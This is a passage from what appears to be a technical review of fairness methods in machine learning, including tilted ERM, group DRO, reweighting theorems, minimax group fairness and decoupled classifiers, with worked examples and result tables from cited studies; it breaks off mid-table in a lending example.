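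The higher tilt doesn't help the worst-off group. If the common and distant cases are two groups, each rule is wrong about everyone in one of them, so the worst-group error is 100% under both rules.

This case is contrived. A slightly more flexible model could treat the distant point separately and get everything right. The result also depends on the fixed size of the scores. If the developer could multiply rule 1's score by any number, the best multiple would be positive for every finite tilt, and the decisions would be the same as rule 1's. (At a multiple of zero, every case has a loss of log 2 and so equal weight, and the common cases outweigh the distant ones.) The example proves that a tilt can do great harm in a limited model, but it doesn't show that this happens often.

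Real data contain distant points too, and a few of them can sway a worst-case objective. With 1,000 training examples, CVaR over the worst 1% is the average of the ten largest losses. One example with a loss of 50 adds about 5 to this average but only 0.05 to the mean. In *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) prove that when extreme losses are common enough, a single observation can change which model has the lowest CVaR on the sample, even if one model is clearly the best for the population. They propose a more stable estimate that limits the influence of extreme losses. This protects against corrupted data, but it can also reduce the influence of people whom the model serves very badly.

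### Group DRO in networks that fit their training data

A large neural network is far more flexible than a choice between two rules, but it learns from a finite sample. Once it interpolates that sample, its average and worst-case training losses agree, and the tilt stops affecting the gradient. At t = 5, an example with a loss of 0.01 gets only about 5% more weight than one with a loss of 0.001. The MinDiff penalty faded in large networks for much the same reason.

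None of this requires the network to make the best decisions on new cases, which it would make in Holland's unrestricted limit. Sagawa and colleagues showed how bad those decisions can be when they compared ERM with group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The CelebA task was to identify blond hair, and the smallest group was blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. In MultiNLI, a model reads two sentences and must decide whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions in MultiNLI often contain words such as "never" or "nothing", so a model can do well on average by looking for them. They grouped the sentence pairs by the correct answer and by whether they contained such a word.

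The experiments used fine-tuned versions of two standard pretrained networks, a 50-layer image network and the language model BERT. The table gives worst-group accuracy (100% minus worst-group error) on new data.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
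| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard training, every network reached at least 99% accuracy on the worst group in the training data. Group DRO barely improved worst-group test accuracy on CelebA or MultiNLI but raised it by 17 points on Waterbirds, so a near-perfect fit to the training data doesn't guarantee that the two objectives produce the same network.

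The results changed when stopping training early, or penalising large weights 1,000 to 10,000 times more heavily than usual, prevented the networks from fitting their training data perfectly. The networks then made some training errors, and the objective determined how those errors were distributed among the groups. On CelebA with the strong penalty, training accuracy on the worst group was 40.4% for ERM and 93.4% for group DRO. Group DRO kept most of this advantage on new images.

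Sagawa and colleagues report overall gains of 10 to 40 points in worst-group accuracy. The best group DRO result beat the best ERM result by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was only one to three points below ERM's. One form of regularisation, a stronger weight penalty, brought no improvement on MultiNLI.

Networks still generalised less well on small groups. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO and a strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried adding C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant that the developer chooses. This adds about 0.13 × C for a group of 56 images and about 0.02 × C for a group of 3,500. The larger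 addition pushes training towards an especially low loss on small groups, whose results are likely to get worse on new data.

### The reweighting theorem

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) offers a theoretical explanation for the failures. It considers any method that gives each training example a weight at every step and updates the model to reduce the weighted average loss. The weights may change during training, so the definition covers group DRO and most other forms of DRO. Tilted ERM also fits, because its gradient is a weighted average of the examples' gradients.

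The argument is simplest for a linear model with the squared loss. Suppose the model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples. The input (1, 0, 0) has the target 1, and the input (1, 1, 0) has the target −1. Each gradient step adds a multiple of each input to the parameters. The weights on the examples affect the size of these multiples, but both inputs have a zero in the third position, so the third parameter stays at zero. The only such model that fits both examples is (1, −2, 0). If training drives the loss to zero, it must therefore end at this model, whatever the weights were.

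The same reasoning works for any number of examples if no input is a weighted sum of the others. Training can only change the model's weights by adding weighted sums of the training inputs, and exactly one model reachable this way fits all the data. Zhai and colleagues tested this by training a linear model with 784 weights on six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1. ERM, fixed example weights that balanced the two digits, and group DRO all converged to the same model. A light penalty on the model's weights did not change this, but a penalty 100 times heavier kept the training loss above zero, and the three methods then gave different models.

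Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide, fully connected networks. As such a network gets wider, each of its weights changes less during training, and the network behaves more like a linear model. The difference between the outputs of a reweighted network and an ERM network at any new input then shrinks towards zero. The proof requires the squared loss, a small learning rate, and example weights that settle at positive values. Tilted ERM would satisfy the last condition if its training losses went to zero, since its example weights would all become equal.

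They also prove that adding a weight penalty makes little difference if the network still fits its training data closely. If the training loss falls below ε, the network's outputs differ from those of the unpenalised ERM network by at most order √ε. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that regularisation helped only when it was strong enough to reduce training accuracy.

This kind of collapse is more worrying for fairness than the one in Holland's theorem, where all the objectives lead to the decisions with the lowest possible error. In a trained network, they lead to whatever model gradient descent reaches from its starting point, and that model may be wrong about most of a small group. But this collapse is easier to avoid, because a developer can stop training early, collect more data or start from a better pretrained network.

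For the logistic loss without a penalty, Zhai and colleagues prove the theorem only for linear models. This is because the logistic loss never reaches zero, so the scores keep growing and a wide network stops resembling a linear model. They also acknowledge that practical networks may not behave like extremely wide ones, and that their results don't apply to early stopping. The theorem describes an idealised case, and group DRO still gained 17 points on Waterbirds under standard training.

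### Losses with heavier tails

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the failure of reweighting to the loss function. The logistic loss of a correctly classified example is close to exp(−m) when its margin m, the size of its score, is large. Giving the example 100 times the weight therefore has the same effect as reducing its margin by log 100, or about 4.6. This is a large change early in training, but it hardly matters once margins grow into the hundreds.

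Wang and colleagues therefore replace the loss at large margins with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/m, where m is the margin. With 1/m, an example with 100 times the weight of another needs 100 times the margin to have the same weighted loss, however long training continues. They prove that for linear classifiers the final boundary then depends on the weights.

The right weights can be much larger than the imbalance between classes. Wang and colleagues study two clusters of points, one of them much rarer in training. They prove that weighting the rare class by about τ³, where τ is the imbalance ratio, can bring the test error close to zero. For a ratio of ten to one, that weight is about 1,000, while the natural choice would be 10. In the same setting, a classifier trained on the logistic loss has an error of at least 12.5% when the imbalance is severe enough.

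They also tested the idea on networks trained without regularisation until they fit all their training data. One task was to tell cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in training. The other used 2% of the CelebA training images, including 33 from the smallest group. With weights, the new loss beat the usual one on both datasets, by up to 9% in test accuracy. Raising the weights to a higher power improved results further with the new loss but made little difference with the usual one. When they combined each loss with group DRO on CelebA, the new loss had a worst-group accuracy 8% higher than a leading alternative designed for imbalanced data.

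This remedy probably won't work for a tilt on individual losses in a network that interpolates. Wang and colleagues fixed the weights in advance, so the rare class kept its extra weight throughout training. A tilt's weights depend on the losses and become equal as the losses approach zero. Changing the tail of the loss doesn't prevent that, so a long-trained tilted model should still end up close to an untilted one trained on the same heavier-tailed loss.

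Developers can also set higher target scores for minority examples instead of giving their losses more weight. Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators*, analyse linear models that fit these targets exactly. In a simulation with 190 majority and 10 minority examples, worst-group error fell as they raised the minority targets to 20, compared with about 1 for the majority. Above 20, the majority became the group with the highest error. Their theory shows that the improvement in worst-group error comes with lower average accuracy.

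### Model size and the worst group

If the trouble comes from fitting the training data too well, larger networks might do worse on small groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* when they gave every group the same total weight in training. On CelebA, worst-group error on new images was 25.6% for their smallest network and above 60% for networks large enough to interpolate. On Waterbirds, it rose from 26.6% for a small model to at least 42.4% for interpolating ones. Average error fell with size on both datasets.

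They suggest that large models tend to fit the data in the way that requires them to memorise the fewest examples. In a set of 1,000 photographs, for example, the background might match the type of bird in 950, while the bird's shape is clear enough to identify it in 900. A model that relies on the background must memorise 50 exceptions, whereas one that relies on shape must memorise 100. A large model would therefore tend to rely on the background, and would fail on new photographs of waterbirds on land.

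Giving the 50 exceptions more weight doesn't reduce their number, but discarding data can change which rule has fewer exceptions. If the developer keeps only 50 of the 950 matching photographs, a background rule still has 50 exceptions, while a shape rule now has about 10. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large network trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small network trained on all of it, both on average and for the worst group. In simulations, they found that increasing network size no longer hurt the worst group when the groups were equally large or the misleading feature was uninformative enough.

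In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion about size. They trained image and language networks of many sizes and found that larger ones did no worse on the worst group. Larger pretrained networks consistently did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. Size made little difference on CelebA, and networks trained from scratch did not improve with size.

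The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because Pham and colleagues used ordinary ERM. Sagawa and colleagues had found that ERM did badly on the worst group at every network size, so a larger network had less room to make its results worse. In those earlier experiments, larger networks mostly lost the benefit of reweighting. Pham and colleagues still found that group DRO generally did better than ERM, and recommended it when the developer knows the groups.

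Later results also suggest that larger models are more accurate on the worst group, but they are less encouraging about the accuracy gap between groups. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested four families of vision-language models from 2024 and 2025 on five image datasets, without further training. In every family, the largest model had the highest average worst-group accuracy. But in the LLaVA family, the gap grew from 3.9 points for the smallest model to 7.3 for the largest, because the better-off groups gained more.

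### Holland's experiment

Holland tested tilted ERM on four standard image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, FashionMNIST and SVHN. The networks ranged from one with a single hidden layer to one with 34 layers, and Holland trained each from scratch for 250 passes through the data. For each method, Holland tried ten settings, kept the one with the highest accuracy on validation data, and repeated the procedure five times on each dataset.

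In all twenty trials, the best tilt was 0, which is ordinary ERM. The best setting for DRO was also equivalent to ERM in every trial on two of the datasets. CVaR was the exception among the worst-case objectives, as its best settings left out the lowest 14% to 46% of losses on average. All the methods could reach nearly perfect training accuracy and had about the same accuracy on new images.

A tilt of 0 came first every time. If the tilt had made no difference, 0 would have come first only by chance, about one time in ten. Positive tilts must therefore have changed the networks' decisions and made them slightly less accurate. This is evidence against an exact collapse, even though the result at first seems to support the idea that tilting is pointless in large networks. The cause may simply be that a tilted objective is harder to optimise. These tasks also had ten or more classes, whereas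 Holland's theorem is about two.

We can't tell from the experiment whether a tilt helps fairness, because Holland chose the settings by accuracy and measured no fairness metric. Holland would have chosen a tilt of 0 over one that raised accuracy for a small group by ten points but lowered overall accuracy by half a point. By the same criterion, ERM would have beaten Sagawa and colleagues' best group DRO networks on CelebA.

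### Recent comparisons with ERM

In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026), Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues ran one of the few recent direct tests of tilting. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images with added noise, blur, weather effects and other distortions. ERM had an error of 25.1%. Tilting individual losses gave an error of 26.0% when they chose the tilt's strength on clean images, and 24.4% when they chose it on images with the same kinds of distortion. Training on slightly altered images that were hard for the network reduced the error much more, to 19.5%, so a larger improvement than the tilt achieved was possible.

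The tilt did improve calibration on the distorted images, where the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.159 to 0.142. This benefit is plausible because a tilt makes a model less confident, and networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar images. The result is also more evidence that the tilt can change a network's probabilities without improving its decisions.

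A second test used a reward model, which predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The model was trained on comparisons about helpfulness and tested on comparisons about harmlessness. The error was 49.0% with ERM and 49.2% with the tilt, both close to guessing. Adding random noise to the inputs reduced the error to 38.8%.

Waterbirds was the only dataset on which Hanselle and colleagues applied the tilt to groups. A moderate tilt raised worst-group accuracy from 76.6% to 82.4%, averaged over three runs. The extreme setting, which corresponds to group DRO, gave about 80%, but the difference from the moderate tilt was within the normal variation between runs. About a fifth of the training batches contained no images from the smallest group, so the tilt could not give that group more weight in those steps.

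ERM's 76.6% is 16.6 points above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for the same dataset and a network of the same depth. Changes in the ordinary training procedure therefore made nearly three times as much difference as the tilt.

Tan and colleagues' benchmark supports a similar point on a larger scale. They used over 10,000 hours of GPU time to tune ERM and 13 other methods on seven image datasets. Two of these are medical datasets on malignant skin conditions, with patients grouped by age in HAM10000 and by skin type in Fitz17k. In the table, an equalized-odds score of 100 means the groups have equal rates. The gap penalty is GapReg, which adds a fairness term to the training loss.

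| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Equalized odds, ERM | Equalized odds, group DRO | Equalized odds, gap penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 83.8 | 83.5 | 81.9 | 78.7 | 93.9 |
| UTKFace | 91.8 | 91.4 | 97.6 | 97.1 | 98.1 |
| FairFace | 66.3 | 65.2 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 96.2 |
| Facet | 64.3 | 64.1 | 96.5 | 93.8 | 98.9 |
| HAM10000 | 84.7 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 90.9 | 98.2 |
| Fitz17k | 88.4 | 90.1 | 94.9 | 94.4 | 95.5 |
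| Waterbirds | 84.2 | 84.5 | 66.5 | 67.3 | 87.5 |

(The worst-group columns show accuracy, or AUC for the two medical datasets.)

Group DRO beat ERM in worst-group performance on only two of the seven datasets, and in equalized odds on three. The gap penalty improved equalized odds on every dataset except FairFace, but lowered overall accuracy or AUC on all but Waterbirds. This is fairly strong evidence that a developer who wants to improve a parity metric should optimize that metric directly. It also suggests that such penalties can still work in well-tuned networks, despite the cases in which they lost their effect. For the worst group, randomly distorting the training images was a better choice than group DRO, since it matched or beat ERM on all seven datasets.

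These results look very different from Sagawa and colleagues' partly because Tan and colleagues defined the groups by the sensitive attribute alone. On Waterbirds, for example, all the birds shown on land were one group, so good results on landbirds could hide poor results on waterbirds. The ERM baseline was also unusually strong because Tan and colleagues chose its settings based on accuracy in each group.

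Group DRO can still greatly improve worst-group accuracy when ERM fails badly on a narrow group. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 41.7% for ERM and 74.5% for group DRO. But average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 78.9%, a much larger drop than on Sagawa and colleagues' datasets. Whether this trade-off is acceptable in a hospital would depend on which mistakes the model makes and their consequences.

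For language models, *UNMASK* (2026) reports MultiNLI results for ERM and for a method that trains a first model and then gives more weight to the examples that model got wrong. With BERT, worst-group accuracy was 62.1% for ERM and 62.5% with reweighting. With RoBERTa, a later and better pretrained model of the same kind, it was 71.3% for ERM and 70.1% with reweighting. Switching to RoBERTa raised ERM's worst-group accuracy by about nine points, while reweighting brought no clear improvement with either model. Other methods in the comparison reached 73.9% with BERT and 77.0% with RoBERTa.

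### An experiment that could settle the question

These comparisons vary the dataset, the groups, the network and the tuning at once. Hanselle and colleagues tested tilts on individuals and on groups, but never on the same data. A decisive experiment would start from one pretrained network and one dataset with known groups, and apply a range of tilts to both individuals and groups. It would repeat this with different network sizes, amounts of training data and strengths of regularisation, to cover networks that fit their data loosely through to ones that interpolate it.

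The researchers would have to tune ERM as much as the tilted objectives and choose the settings for every method by the same fairness metric. They should also include ERM with a moved decision threshold, since that reproduced most of the benefit of tilting in Li and colleagues' experiment on HIV data. They should measure worst-group error and at least one parity metric on new data.

The smallest test group in *UNMASK*'s comparison had 87 sentence pairs, so a single pair changed its accuracy by more than one percentage point. At 70% accuracy, the standard error for that group is about five points. Reducing it to one point would take about 2,100 examples from the group.

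Varying the amount of data separately from the size of the network would help to distinguish the two explanations for why the tilt loses its effect. If interpolation is the cause, the tilt should lose its effect in large networks that train for a long time, even while they do badly on small groups, and early stopping should restore the effect. If the network is approaching Holland's unrestricted limit, the tilt should stop changing decisions as the data grow, with or without early stopping, and each group's error should approach that of the Bayes-optimal classifier.

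## Whether the tilt applies to individuals or to groups

Holland's theorem is about a tilt on individual losses. Many fairness applications instead average the losses within each group first and then tilt the averages, so that the developer minimises

(1/t) × log[ average over groups of exp(t × group loss) ].

Like the ordinary tilt, the group tilt starts from a plain average at t = 0, in this case of the group losses. At very large t it approaches the largest group loss, which is the group DRO objective. Li and colleagues weight the groups by size, so their version starts from ordinary ERM at t = 0 but has the same limit at large t. They also allow a second tilt within each group. If the two tilts are equal, the formula no longer depends on the groups and reduces to the ordinary tilt on individuals.

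Tilting over individuals rather than groups makes little difference once a network interpolates its training data, but it can make a large difference in the unrestricted model.

### One input, two groups

Suppose a model receives the same input for everyone. Group A makes up 80% of people, and 90% of its members have the positive outcome. Group B makes up the other 20%, and 20% of its members have the positive outcome. With identical inputs, the model must apply the same rule to both groups, although that rule may involve chance.

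Overall, 76% of people have the positive outcome, so ERM predicts it for everyone. A tilt on individual losses gives the same decision at every t, because it divides the positive score by 1 + t, which leaves it positive.

Applying the tilt to groups can lead to a different decision. If the model predicts the positive outcome with probability q, its error is 0.9 − 0.8q in group A and 0.2 + 0.6q in group B. These are equal at q = 0.5. Raising q from there increases the error in B, and lowering it increases the error in A, so a coin flip gives the lowest worst-group error.

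| Objective or rule | Error, group A | Error, group B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (positive for everyone) | 10% | 80% | 24% |
| Group tilt, t = 1 | 34% | 62% | 39% |
| Group tilt, t = 5 | 47% | 52% | 48% |
| Lowest worst-group error (coin flip) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Negative for everyone | 90% | 20% | 76% |

The two tilted rows apply the formula to the group errors, weighting both groups equally. The model then predicts the positive outcome for 71% of people at t = 1 and 54% at t = 5. Below about t = 0.41, it still predicts the positive outcome for everyone.

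A group tilt can therefore change decisions even when the model can be any function of the input. The change is not clearly an improvement. Compared with ERM, the coin flip lowers group B's error by 30 points but raises group A's by 40 and more than doubles the overall error.

If the developer rules out random decisions, the worst-group objective changes nothing here, because the worst-group error is 80% for predicting the positive outcome for everyone and 90% for predicting the negative outcome for everyone. But if only 5% of group B had the positive outcome, these errors would be 95% and 90%, and predicting the negative outcome for everyone would be better under this objective.

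None of this affects the parity metrics. The model treats everyone alike, so both groups have the same positive decision rate, true positive rate and false positive rate under every rule in the table. ERM already satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, even though it misclassifies 80% of group B.

Now suppose the input reveals the group. ERM predicts the positive outcome for group A and the negative one for group B, with errors of 10% and 20%, or 12% overall. No other rule has a lower error in either group, so this one also minimises the group tilt at any t, the worst-group error and every other increasing function of the two group errors. The 10-point gap between the groups remains, and the developer could close it only by raising group A's error, for instance by predicting the negative outcome for a random eighth of its members. That would raise both group A's error and the overall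 error to 20%. Parity metrics are much worse under the ERM rule than before, since everyone in group A gets a positive decision and nobody in group B does.

### When a group objective agrees with ERM

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, work out the general conditions. They assume unlimited data, an unrestricted model, and either the log loss or the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. If the developer gives each group g a weight μ(g) and minimises the weighted sum of the group losses, the best prediction at an input x is

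Σ μ(g) × p(x | g) × P(Y = 1 | x, g) / Σ μ(g) × p(x | g),

where both sums run over the groups. This is an average of the groups' true probabilities at that input, in which a group counts for more if it has a higher weight or if the input is more common in it. A group tilt also amounts to some choice of weights. In the example with one input, ERM's weights of 80% and 20% give a prediction of 0.76, while weights of 3/7 and 4/7 give exactly one half.

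Each group's loss then has two parts. One is the lowest loss that anyone could achieve for that group with these inputs. The other measures how far the shared prediction is from the group's own true probability. The weights affect only the second part, which Martinez and colleagues show disappears for every group in two situations:

- Group membership gives no further information about the outcome once the input is known.
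- The input reveals the group.

In both situations, ERM already gives every group its lowest possible loss, so a group tilt changes nothing. These losses may still differ between groups. To remove that difference, the developer has to find better inputs or make some predictions worse.

If only the decisions matter and the threshold is one half, a weaker condition is enough for a group objective to require the same decisions as ERM in an unrestricted model. The more likely outcome at each input only has to be the same in every group. For example, suppose people with a certain input have a 90% chance of the positive outcome in one group and a 60% chance in the other. Every weighted average of the two is above one half, so the weights change the reported probability but not the decision.

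When the groups are the two outcome classes, weighting them differently multiplies an unrestricted model's predicted odds at every input by the same factor. The weighting changes the predictions unless the inputs fully determine the outcome, but it keeps people in the same order, so the effect is the same as moving the decision threshold. This probably explains why moving the threshold achieved most of the benefit of class tilting in Li and colleagues' experiment on HIV data.

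### Reweighting whole groups

After proving that DRO over individuals collapses, Hu and colleagues looked for a version that doesn't. They traced the collapse to the freedom of the reweighting, which can raise the weight of any high-loss case regardless of what happens to the others. In their structured DRO, the developer divides the data into groups, and only the groups' shares of the population can change. If the chi-squared divergence limits the change to a small amount δ, the objective becomes

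overall loss + √δ × standard deviation of the group losses,

where larger groups count for more in the standard deviation. This is close to Williamson and Menon's penalty on unequal group losses. Hu and colleagues suggest grouping data by class, by subcategory, or by the time and place of collection, because data from the same situation are likely to become more or less common together.

They added structured DRO to their comparison of linear models on eight datasets, using the classes as groups. On four of these datasets, they also merged several classes into one and used the original classes as groups. They measured ordinary error on new data and worst-case error, the highest error that a limited shift in the groups' shares could produce. The table shows five of the twelve comparisons.

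| Data and groups | Error, ERM | Error, individual DRO | Error, structured DRO | Worst case, ERM | Worst case, individual DRO | Worst case, structured DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, classes | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Phishing, classes | 6.1% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Satimage, classes | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups, subcategories | 19.0% | 20.6% | 23.3% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 31.1% |
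| Letter, subcategories | 17.5% | 28.0% | 34.2% | 52.1% | 60.1% | 43.0% |

Structured DRO had the lowest worst-case error in eleven of the twelve comparisons and practically tied with ERM in the other, on Satimage. It also raised the ordinary error in eleven comparisons, nearly doubling it in the last row. DRO over individuals had a lower worst-case error than ERM in only two comparisons. This is fairly strong evidence that the choice of what to reweight matters, at least for linear models. But none of the groups was demographic, and where the groups were the classes, moving the threshold might have worked as well.

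### Training a classifier for each group

If a model's capacity is limited, reducing one group's error can increase another's, even when group membership is one of the inputs. Dwork and colleagues measure this with the cost of coupling, which is the largest difference, over all data distributions, between the loss of the best single classifier of a given type and that of the best set of separate classifiers, one for each group. They prove that the cost is at least 1/4 for linear classifiers and for decision trees of limited size.

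When these classifiers make yes-or-no decisions, there are some distributions for which any single classifier will be wrong about some group at least 25 percentage points more often than another classifier of the same type would be. Dwork and colleagues add that similar results are possible for neural networks of limited size, although the proof would be more complex.

Training a separate (or "decoupled") classifier for each group removes the competition between groups. Each classifier affects only its own group's loss, so minimising each group's average loss also minimises every increasing function of the group losses. Tilting between groups therefore doesn't change which classifiers are best.

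The main drawback is a shortage of data for small groups. Dwork and colleagues therefore let each group's classifier learn from everyone, but with less weight on outsiders. For a group with n members in the training data and m people outside it, they minimise

n × loss in the group + θ × m × loss outside it,

where θ is between 0 and 1. If a classifier that does well in one group usually does well in the others, the best θ is close to 1. Once the group has enough examples of its own, the best θ is 0. In their experiments, they chose θ by cross-validation.

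### Minimax group fairness

Separate classifiers can't be used where the law forbids using group membership in the decision. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) also points out that separate classifiers require groups that don't overlap, whereas a developer may want to protect people by race, by sex and by combinations of the two. Minimax group fairness avoids both restrictions. It trains one model with the same goal as group DRO and needs the group labels only during training.

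Martinez and colleagues add a condition to that goal: they consider only models for which lowering one group's loss would raise another's. When the input revealed the group in the earlier example, predicting the negative outcome for a random eighth of group A left the worst-group error at 20%, so group DRO alone would not rule out this pointless harm. The added condition does, and so does a tilt with a finite t, because the tilted objective increases with every group's loss.

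Martinez and colleagues tested their method on clinical notes from intensive care patients, using a neural network to predict who would die. They formed eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Equal sampling from every group | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
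| Minimax | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
| Minimax, then adjusted to equalize accuracy | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

The minimax model raised worst-group accuracy by almost 54 points, but sampling equally from every group raised it by 48. Equalizing accuracy afterwards narrowed the gap without helping the worst group (last row). Because the groups depend on the outcome, some conflict between them was unavoidable, and we can infer little from the large effect about groups defined by age or ethnicity alone.

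The effect was much smaller on the Adult dataset, where the task was to predict income, the groups were men and women, and sex was left out of the inputs. Ordinary logistic regression classified 92.3% of women and 80.5% of men correctly. With minimax training, these figures were 91.9% and 81.0%. A neural network with minimax training still had a gap of 10.8 points between the groups. This resembles the case in which the input reveals the group, where little accuracy can be traded between the groups and a large gap remains.

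Diana and colleagues describe training as a game between a learner and a regulator. In each round, the learner fits a model to the weighted groups, and the regulator multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × group loss), where η is a step size. A group's weight therefore grows exponentially with its accumulated loss, much as in a group tilt. The final model is a random mixture of the models from all rounds.

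An experiment on the COMPAS data about reoffending compared the minimax method with one that equalizes error rates, protecting race and sex groups at the same time. The minimax model's error was about 32.5% in the worst group and as low as 29.5% in others. The equal-error model was wrong about 38% to 39% of people in every group, so equalizing the error rates raised them even for the worst-off group. These are errors on the training data, but the comparison is still a reason to be wary of treating equal error as the goal.

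The method can also limit one kind of mistake. Diana and colleagues minimised the overall error on COMPAS while capping every group's false positive rate. Without a cap, the highest rate in any group was about 37%. With a cap of 5%, the overall error was 39%, and with a cap of zero it was 44%. A cap limits the rate in every group but doesn't require the rates to be equal. The cap also needs a second objective, since a model that never flags anyone has no false positives.

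### When the groups are unknown

All of these methods need group labels during training, which a developer may not have or may not be allowed to collect. Hashimoto and colleagues' DRO uses individual losses instead, on the assumption that members of badly served groups will be among the people with high losses.

In the example with hidden groups, group B is a fifth of the population but two-thirds of the high-loss people. ERM predicts the positive outcome for everyone, so the high-loss people are those with the negative outcome. Members of group B with that outcome make up 16% of the population, and members of group A with it make up 8%. Tilting individual losses still doesn't help group B, because it also raises the weight of the people in group A with the negative outcome and lowers the weight of the people in group B whom the model already gets right. The decision stays the same at every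 t, whereas a tilt on the groups can change it.

Giving more weight to individuals with high losses is more likely to work as a substitute for weighting groups when the model is limited, as in Hashimoto and colleagues' autocomplete system, which had to compromise between dialects. But high losses may also come from wrong labels. If 5% of all labels are wrong at random, a group that makes up a fifth of the population will have only a fifth of the wrong labels. Giving more weight to high losses then mainly teaches the model to reproduce mistakes.

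Known groups can be noisy too. *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022) gives the example of a group whose images come from bad cameras. Its loss will be high under any model, so plain group DRO trains for that group alone. This may severely reduce performance for everyone else in return for a small improvement for that group.

Suppose the lowest possible error is 5% for a group with good cameras and 40% for a group with bad ones. A developer has two models to choose from.

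| Model | Error, good cameras | Error, bad cameras | Worst error | Worst excess over the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 42% | 42% | 2 points |
| 2 | 30% | 41% | 41% | 25 points |

Group DRO selects model 2, which lowers the bad-camera group's error by one point but makes the other group's error five times as high. Słowik and Bottou recommend subtracting a calibration term from each group's loss before taking the maximum. This term is usually the lowest loss that the same type of model can reach when trained for that group alone. With this correction, the objective selects model 1.

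The correction has a moral drawback, because it treats a 40% error as acceptable for people photographed with bad cameras. If those cameras are all in poorer clinics, replacing them may be the fairest remedy. Słowik and Bottou therefore advise developers to decide first whether the best achievable result for each group is good enough. If it isn't, they should find out whether the data or the model is causing the problem, since no form of DRO can do better for a group than a model trained for that group alone.

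They also prove that every solution of a group DRO problem is a stationary point of the average loss on some mixture of the groups. In the one-input example, group DRO with the log loss gives the same prediction as ERM on data in which group B makes up 4/7 of the people. The calibration terms help determine the mixture, so a developer who chooses group DRO still has to decide how much each group should count.

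### Telling a badly served group from noise

A developer can tell which case holds by examining the held-out examples with the highest losses. Training losses are unsuitable because a network that interpolates its training data has hardly any high ones.

Suppose the developer takes the 200 held-out cases with the highest losses and asks independent reviewers to check their labels without seeing the model's predictions. If most of the labels are wrong, giving high losses more weight will do harm. If most are right, the developer can then check which groups the people in those cases belong to. A group that makes up 20% of the population would account for about 40 of the 200 cases by chance, with a standard error of about 6, but in the two-group example it would account for about 133.

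An excess that large could still come from poor data about the group. To check, the developer can train a separate model for that group, using data from other groups to supplement its own, as Dwork and colleagues do. The developer can then compare the two models' errors on new members of the group. For group B, the error would fall from 80% with the shared model to 20% with the separate one, so the shared model fits the group badly. If 55% of group B had the positive outcome instead, both models would be wrong about 45% of the group. The problem would then be in the inputs, and reweighting couldn't fix it.

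Reweighting may not achieve the whole improvement, even when the difference between the two models is large. In the hidden-group example, a coin flip lowers group B's error by only 30 of the possible 60 points, and it raises group A's error. To get the other 30 points, the model needs an input that distinguishes the groups.

This check requires group labels for a few hundred people, which may be feasible when labelling the whole training set isn't. With a labelled test sample, the developer can also run a more direct experiment by training one model with ERM and another with a tilt on individuals, then comparing their worst-group errors. When no labels are available, Słowik and Bottou suggest deploying the system on a trial basis and examining the cases it handles worst for a group the developer has missed. If there is one, the developer can add it to the known groups and train again.

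## Whether lower error and fairness conflict

If a metric improves whenever error falls, it is harmless for tilted and ordinary training to lead to the same decisions, because the developer wants those decisions. Holland's warning matters only for metrics on which the lowest-error classifier does badly. Which metrics those are depends partly on the data.

### Parity metrics when base rates differ

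A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the positive outcome. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and each applicant has either a strong or a weak record. Applicants with a strong record have an 80% chance of repaying and those with a weak record have a 30% chance, whichever group they belong to. Group 1 has 60 applicants with strong records and group 2 has 30, so the base rates are 60% and 45%.

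The classifier with the lowest error approves everyone with a strong record and refuses everyone else.

| Quantity | Group 1 | Group 2 |
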